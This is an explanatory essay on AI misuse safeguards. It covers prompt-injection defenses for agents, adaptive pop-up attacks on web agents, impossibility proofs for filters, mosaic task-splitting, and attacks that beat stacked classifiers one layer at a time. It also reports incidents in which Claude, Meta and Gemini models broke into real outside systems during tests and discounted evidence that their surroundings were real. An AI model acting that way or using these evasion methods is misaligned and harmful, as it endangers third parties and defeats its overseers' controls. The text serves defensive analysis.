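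An agent can't plan its actions in advance for some requests, such as "do everything on my to-do list" when the list is on a web page. Ma and colleagues found that these requests are also the most dangerous for an unprotected agent. Their attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 79% of the time when the request left the choice of action to outside text, and 32% of the time when it specified everything.

Looser rules preserve more of the agent's usefulness. ROPE, a defense from some of the same researchers as *AutoDojo*, allows a sensitive value only if it can be traced to the user. In the main AgentDojo tests, on three models, it lowered task completion by at most 7 points, and adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded about 4% of the time. The drop in task completion was larger elsewhere, about 16 points with DeepSeek-v4-Flash on AgentDojo and about 12 with Gemini 2.5 Flash on a second, more open-ended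 set of tasks. In preliminary results from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against another defense outside the model, and adaptive attacks 2.6%. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, also describes work on finding another way to finish a task after a rule blocks the first.

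### Simpler designs for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular jobs, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways of doing this:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
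|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Use a hostile request to select another action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model settles on its tool calls before reading anything | Change the content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
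| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

A customer-service bot that can only look up an order or link to a settings page loses little by using the first pattern, but a software engineer's assistant would be nearly useless with it.

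Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because what they see determines where they click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and added checks that compare different views of the page. A fake cookie notice and an attack that altered the image's pixels got past these checks.

Most defenses for web agents rely on a model to recognize an attack or an unsuitable action. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (November 2026) tested 21 combinations of agent and defense. Their pop-ups looked like ordinary sign-in or security notices, but the buttons led to a harmful download or a page the attacker controlled. The attacker knew how each defense worked and had up to ten tries at each page. On average, about 92% of the attacks achieved their final goal. SnapGuard,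 the best defense against fixed pop-ups, had limited their success rate to 15.9% on agents that also read the page's code, but the adaptive attack raised that rate to 80.6%.

Most of the other defenses had done little even against the fixed pop-ups, which succeeded about 90% of the time with no defense. The agents used a small model with 8 billion weights. When the team retrained one detector on its attack pages, compromises on the original pages fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for agents that read the code. A browser that blocks all downloads and unapproved sites would not need to distinguish harmful pop-ups from harmless ones, though it would also stop some legitimate work.

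### Limits on the customer

CaMeL protects an honest user from malicious instructions in text that someone else wrote. When the user is the attacker, the provider has to limit what the user can do.

Identity checks establish who a user is but not what they intend, and someone using a stolen account passes them. Restricted access, as with Claude Mythos 5, gives the provider a reason to trust each customer, but it also turns away many people with legitimate uses.

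Limits on queries slow down automated attacks. If an attack needs N queries and the provider allows q per account per day, an attacker with a accounts needs

t = N / (a · q)

days. At 1,000 queries a day, the UK AI Security Institute's 660,000-query search against Anthropic's classifiers would take 660 days with one account but less than a week with 100. Query limits therefore depend on identity checks that make accounts hard to get.

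The provider can also look for patterns across many requests. Suppose one customer in 100,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is 20 times as likely as anyone else to set off each alarm. After k alarms, the odds that a customer is an attacker are about

(1/100,000) × 20ᵏ

Three alarms give a probability of about 7%, and four give about 62%. These figures assume that the alarms are independent, so they overstate the case against a chemist doing legitimate work. To catch an attacker who uses several accounts, the provider also has to look for signs that the accounts are linked, such as shared payment details.

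### Isolation that was not there

Isolation limits which machines and networks an agent can reach. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

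In Anthropic's four cases, the weak point was the setup, which left the connection open, so the models didn't have to defeat any isolation. Anthropic still judged the models' behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Without a barrier, the models' own judgment remained as a safeguard, and it also failed.

A proof that isolation software works correctly would not have prevented this, because the proof applies only if somebody has installed the software and chosen the right settings. Testers can check this by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before they start the model. They can also use a separate system to monitor for outgoing connections.

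### Proofs about the outside world

CaMeL's policies concern tool calls, but people care about the effects of those calls. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes extending formal guarantees to these effects. A verifier would check a proof that the effects predicted by a world model stay within a safety specification. The AI system could remain a black box, as long as the verifier could check its output.

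Engineers already do something similar for aircraft controllers, where the surroundings are well understood and the rules are precise. Doing this for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model and the specification are right. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

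(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is only about 37%. The guarantee weakens quickly over a long task, and ε is an estimate that somebody has to justify. Human behavior is especially hard to predict, so they suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. A wider range is more likely to include what people really do but makes the proof harder to find.

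They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough to model. Even if that is true, people might not be able to inspect and check such a model. Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build one, but it doesn't make the assumptions correct.

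Recent work hasn't removed the difficulty. Yu's review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that software can formally analyze and whose error can be measured.

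### Keeping the weights secret

Because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's permissions, isolation and account checks, the provider's guarantee against misuse is limited by the security of the weights:

P(harm) ≤ P(weights leak) + P(harm | weights stay secret)

If the chance of a leak is 5% and the chance of harm without one is 0.1%, the bound is 5.1%. Making the account checks twice as good would lower it only to 5.05%. For an open-weight model, the leak term is 1, so the bound provides no guarantee.

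This applies when the person running the model is the attacker. An honest user who runs an open-weight model inside CaMeL is still protected against planted instructions, because whoever wrote those instructions doesn't control the user's software.

Developers protect closed weights with the same kinds of tools, including file permissions, isolated machines and identity checks for staff. A wrong setting in these protections could be worse than one in a test environment, because a developer can reconnect or shut down a test but can't recall copied weights.

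## Whether one layer can be enough, and what stacking adds

One layer can be enough when the harm is a particular action that ordinary software can block, such as sending an email. Misuse is harder to guarantee against, because the harm usually comes from what a person later does with the model's answer. One argument is that defenses against misuse have to sit mainly outside the model. Another, which seems to contradict it, is that filters outside the model can't be enough.

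### The argument from missing context

*AI safety is not a model property*, the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, rests on three premises:

1. Whether an answer does harm depends mostly on how somebody uses it.
2. The person asking decides how much of this context the model sees, and an attacker leaves out the incriminating part.
3. A model that can't tell good uses from bad ones must help with both or refuse both, and refusing both costs too much.

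A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never shows the model. A model could be guaranteed never to write a phishing email only if it refused to write any emails. Disinformation is similar, because an attacker can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. The essay cites research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

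Narayanan and Kapoor name two harms that don't depend on context: sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorized. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but a reader pointed out that a model lacks the context to know whether the subject consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that tradeoff worthwhile.

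This weakens the claim that refusing good and bad uses alike costs too much, because sometimes it costs little. Suppose a share q of the people who make a certain request are malicious. Helping one of them does extra harm H, beyond what they could have done without the model, and helping anybody else does an amount of good B. Refusing everyone is right if

q · H > (1 − q) · B

If one request in 1,000 is malicious and B is 1, refusal is worthwhile once H exceeds 999. The harm from helping with a phishing email is probably well below that, since the attacker could write one by hand. The harm from detailed help with a nerve agent surely exceeds it. Neither decision requires identifying the person asking.

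Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay along these lines in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models isn't useless, so they and O'Keefe disagree about how many dangerous requests resemble the email and how many resemble the nerve agent.

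Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so a model guaranteed not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 partly supports them, because even the improved classifier couldn't tell a drug developer from a weapon maker by the text of a request. But the company decided that blocking professionals' questions was an acceptable tradeoff, at least until it could vet the people asking.

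In cybersecurity, the text of a request may be becoming less useful for identifying dangerous attackers. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of the company's models, reports that the highest-risk attackers currently stand out by the techniques they ask about. The team expects this to become less true as more attackers ask about the same techniques. It expects the dangerous ones to stand out instead by the software they build around the model to chain the stages of an attack together. The model receives the individual requests, but not necessarily any information about that software.

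Moving the defense outside the model doesn't automatically supply the missing context, though. A provider that monitors accounts can't see the page behind the phishing link either, but it can judge hundreds of requests together, wait for evidence from an actual attack, and give a human analyst time to decide. The defenses with the most context, such as the scanner that checks the victim's incoming email, are even further from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the effort to go into those defenses, but they admit that such defenses place a heavy burden on the rest of society.

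### A proof about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. They conclude that nobody can make a model safe just by putting filters around it, which seems to rule out much of the above.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing. The person making the puzzle multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is

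r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r, then squaring the result, and so on t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. As far as anybody knows, a person who has n but not p and q must do all t squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The maker knows p and q and can take a shortcut by computing

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

and then r^e mod n. For example, with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow way takes ten squarings. The shortcut gives e = 1,024 mod 60 = 4, and 2⁴ = 16, which is also the result of the ten squarings.

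In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, open it and answer the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle in time. It can't detect the puzzle either, because without the solution the puzzle looks exactly like the random variation in ordinary prompts.

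The result depends on several conditions, which deployed systems meet to different degrees:

| Condition in the proof | Deployed systems |
|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzles exist | Probably true, since cryptographers have several candidates |
| Ordinary prompts vary a great deal | True |
| The filter is much weaker than the model | Usually true, because a large filter is slow and expensive |
| The filter can't see inside the model | True for an outsider's filter, but not for a developer's probe |
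| The model recovers and opens hidden puzzles | True of the model built for the proof |

The last condition limits the result most. Ball and colleagues prove that there is at least one model that no fast filter can protect, but they don't prove this for every model. They built their model by adding a procedure for finding and solving puzzles, which a developer has no reason to add.

Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behavior is contrived, but they point to cryptography, where flaws that looked artificial have later led to real losses. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by exploiting a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. They also note that existing models sometimes behave differently in training and in deployment. This is evidence that models can have unexpected modes, but not that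 they have this particular one.

Their better reply is that a regulator or customer who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever is inside it, so a single bad case defeats the guarantee. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to a model's weights, which seems right. A developer, by contrast, can look inside the model it trained, as Anthropic does by combining its classifier with a probe.

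A filter will miss a harmful request if interpreting it takes more computation than the filter can do, and the first generation of Anthropic's classifiers did miss harmful answers in disguised wording. But the revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. The theorem supports this only for the worst possible model. How much computation a filter for an actual model needs is an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic cut the computation its classifiers need nearly thirtyfold without an obvious loss of robustness, but an automated attack still got past them months later.

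### Filtering answers, and rewriting questions

Checking the answer instead of the prompt does not always avoid the problem. Ball and colleagues also prove that, for some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model, can detect the harmful answers.

The argument here depends mostly on the assumption that the harm is something neither the model nor the filter can check, and that it only shows up once somebody acts on the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of clients. They acknowledge that a filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognize. Instructions for making a known chemical weapon are much closer to that case. The person asking also has to be able to understand the answer, so a filter with that person's information and computing power has a fair chance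 of understanding it too.

A related obstacle applies to filters that rewrite prompts to try to destroy anything hidden in the wording. Ball and colleagues prove that such a filter fails if an attacker can hide a request the way a watermark is hidden in text, so that it survives the filter's edits. The proof covers only the kinds of edit that a watermark can survive, and they note that nobody can yet make a watermark that survives every kind.

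The first version of the paper draws the philosophical conclusion that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. It also argues that a filter as capable as the model would itself need aligning, and that if people could trust such a filter, they might as well use it in place of the model. The second argument overlooks that a classifier that can only answer "allow" or "block" has far fewer ways to do harm than an equally capable model that writes whatever a customer asks for.

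Ball and colleagues' results also cover only filters that judge or edit text, not a rule that an agent may not send email or a scanner that blocks a fraudulent web page. The two arguments are therefore compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor show that judging a request by itself is often not enough, and Ball and colleagues show that a weak outside judge can't be reliable for every possible model.

### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

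Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already used computer science to argue for something like Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behavior has a given property, such as being malicious. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but reply that malware detection is hard in practice as well.

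Their second point is that, for any answer a provider allows, somebody could invent a code in which that answer stands for a forbidden one. If the user might know that code, the provider can't be sure the answer is harmless, so it must either allow everything or forbid everything.

This argument is valid but proves less than it seems to. If a code turns the sentence "It may rain tomorrow" into a complete set of weapon instructions, those instructions are already in the codebook, and the model's output adds almost no information. A code that doesn't contain the answer, such as ordinary encryption, produces text that looks like gibberish, which a provider can refuse to send. The attacker also has to specify the code in the request, and a classifier that checks the request along with the answer may detect it.

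The third argument is much harder to answer. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, the attacker splits a forbidden task into individually permissible parts, requests them in separate conversations and combines the results. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Each of its functions can be benign in other programs. Because nothing is disguised, even a perfectly accurate classifier would allow every part.

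An attacker with a 60% chance of getting each of ten harmful answers has only a 0.6% chance of getting them all. But if the attacker can replace them with ten harmless questions, each with a 99% chance of an answer, the probability becomes

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

Splitting a task into harmless parts has two limits. The attacker must know how the parts fit together, which a novice may not, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model might supply that knowledge too. Also, some tasks don't divide this way. Every function in a piece of ransomware may have an ordinary use, but a step that makes a pathogen more dangerous has few innocent uses. Splitting therefore threatens a guarantee about hacking more than one about biological weapons, though it can still help with the routine laboratory work that a weapon also requires.

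Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. Monitoring can help because requests that seem harmless separately may look suspicious together. An attacker can respond by spreading the requests over several accounts or companies, so that no single provider sees them all together.

### The arithmetic of several layers

Since every layer has gaps, developers use several. The usual argument for doing so is that an attack has to get through all of them. If three layers each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets through is

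0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Without independence, the correct sum is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

Suppose one attack in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all the layers share, so it gets through however many there are. Each layer still misses one attack in 100 overall, so only a tenth of its misses come from the shared weakness. The table shows how many attacks get through.

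| Number of layers | Independent failures | A tenth of each layer's misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With three layers, the small overlap makes the system about a thousand times worse than it would be if the layers failed independently. The second layer still helps a lot, but further layers of the same kind add almost nothing.

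Layers can share a weakness for many reasons. Two classifiers may come from the same base model or be trained on examples from the same program. Among the image classifiers, pictures that fooled one often fooled another, and combinations of weak defenses were barely harder to beat than the individual defenses. An extreme case is a harmful task split into requests that are each harmless alone, because refusals, probes and classifiers will all let them through. Adding a fourth layer that checks text won't fix that, but one that monitors the whole account might.

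A developer can test for overlap by collecting the attacks that beat one layer and measuring how many of them also beat the next. If the second layer misses 1% of all attacks but 20% of those that got past the first, the share of attacks that beat both layers is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by 20%, not by 1%.

False alarms also accumulate. Three layers that each wrongly refuse 0.5% of harmless requests will together refuse about 1.5%, if their mistakes don't overlap. To keep the total at 0.5%, a developer has to make each layer less sensitive, which loses some of the protection that stacking added.

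### Breaking layers one at a time

Even a measured overlap describes only a fixed collection of attacks, and an adaptive attacker doesn't pick attacks at random. A lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations. But if each dial clicks at the right position, a thief can set them one by one in at most 300 tries.

The same applies to layers. Suppose it takes an average of N₁ attempts to find something that beats the first layer, N₂ for the next and N₃ for the last. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about

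N₁ × N₂ × N₃

attempts. One who can tell which layer stopped an attempt, and can keep the part that already works, needs about

N₁ + N₂ + N₃

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that layered safeguards can stop ordinary attacks and still fail against an attacker who defeats the layers one at a time. If each of three layers takes 100 attempts to defeat, that attacker needs 300 attempts, instead of the million needed to defeat all three at once. The UK AI Security Institute's team attacked Anthropic's classifiers in a similar way, dealing with the model's refusals separately.

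The sum is a lower estimate because a trick that gets past one layer may interfere with the trick for the next, or garble the request so badly that the model gives a poor answer. The attacker then has to find tricks that also work together, which takes more effort than finding each one separately.

A provider can also make the layers harder to tell apart. If the customer gets the same reply at the same speed whichever layer blocked the request, an attacker learns less about which one did. Account bans increase the benefit. If the provider closes an account after 50 blocked attempts, an attacker needs about six accounts to make 300 attempts and 20,000 to make a million.

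Even when the effort needed to beat each layer adds up rather than multiplying, the stack is normally at least as hard to beat as its hardest layer, so stacking is still worthwhile. But in a safety case, a developer can't multiply the rates at which attacks get past three mediocre layers and conclude that together they are strong, without evidence that the layers fail independently and that an attacker can't work on them separately.

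### Going around the stack

Costs add up only along one route. Attackers usually have several and can take the cheapest:

attacker's cost = the smallest total, over all routes, of the costs of the layers on that route

Suppose it costs $14,000 to beat the layers around a hosted model and $200 to remove the refusals from an open-weight model. If the open-weight model is good enough for the job, the attacker pays $200, and doubling the strength of the hosted layers doesn't change that. The same reasoning applies between companies, as FAR.AI's comparison of hosted models showed.

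An open-weight model is protected only by the layers inside its weights because, as Casper and colleagues point out, whoever runs it can easily disable the rest. The internal layers can still be stacked, but they differ greatly in how much work they add for an attacker. Refusals add almost none, and resistance to fine-tuning has so far added at most several hundred training steps in outside tests. Missing knowledge can add much more if the data needed to restore it is hard to get.

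Attackers already use this route. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen this rise since September. Attackers were using software originally designed for testing an organization's own defenses, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The resellers offer unauthorized access to hosted models, which also lets attackers get around identity checks. The NCSC had earlier forecast that the release of capable open models would probably make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defense.

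The report gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency said ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that later ones might be stealthier. Security practice and detection are defenses at the point of attack, and they work whichever model the attacker uses.

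The models still mattered, even though the weaknesses were familiar. The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, so they could find in minutes an unprotected system that might once have gone unnoticed for years. An official at the agency also expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Many organizations already knew what they should fix but hadn't fixed it.

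### Whether to release the weights

The open-weight policy question is when a developer should publish a model whose safeguards other people can remove. For each kind of misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor propose judging the marginal risk, which is how much the release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in the making of intimate images without consent.

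Assessing marginal risk is a sensible way to compare one release with the alternatives, but each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new open model makes attackers 10% more effective than the previous one did, no single release looks important, but ten of them make attackers about 2.6 times as effective. A developer also can't take a release back if the estimate was wrong, so the assessment has to consider what people will later build around the model as well as what it can do at release.

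The answer also depends on which defenses remain after release. When flaws in software are found faster, defenders can partly keep up, because companies can patch the flaws, organizations can install the patches, and the same open models can help both. Nobody can protect people from a new pathogen that quickly, so the case for keeping dangerous biology out of the training data is stronger, and the filtering results suggest this is possible without much loss elsewhere. Hacking can't be separated from programming in the same way, so the developer of a strong open coding model has to accept some of the risk or not publish the weights.

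Regulation could close part of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would restore an outer layer when customers rent access to an open model. It wouldn't apply to people who run the model on their own machines, and an illegal reseller is unlikely to comply.

### Limited ability as a safeguard

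If a model can't do serious harm, weak safeguards matter less. Much of the present confidence about some risks depends on models being this limited, even for hosted models with many layers of safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that the company's models cause a catastrophe through misaligned behavior. Its argument is also a kind of stack, with claims about what the models can do, how likely they are to be misaligned, and whether safeguards would prevent the harm. These claims vary in strength. The report calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely," but says only that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

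Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. The review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that none of the conclusions changed.

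So safety depended mostly on one layer, which developers are working to remove. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, found that the length of software task a model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year. They also found that capabilities were becoming harder to measure, which makes it harder to tell when an argument from inability no longer holds.

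METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

A developer that hosts its model can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model once it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. A developer that has released the weights can't do any of this for the copies people already have. Other people can keep fine-tuning those copies and building better software around them, so a model that wasn't capable enough to be dangerous at release may become dangerous later.
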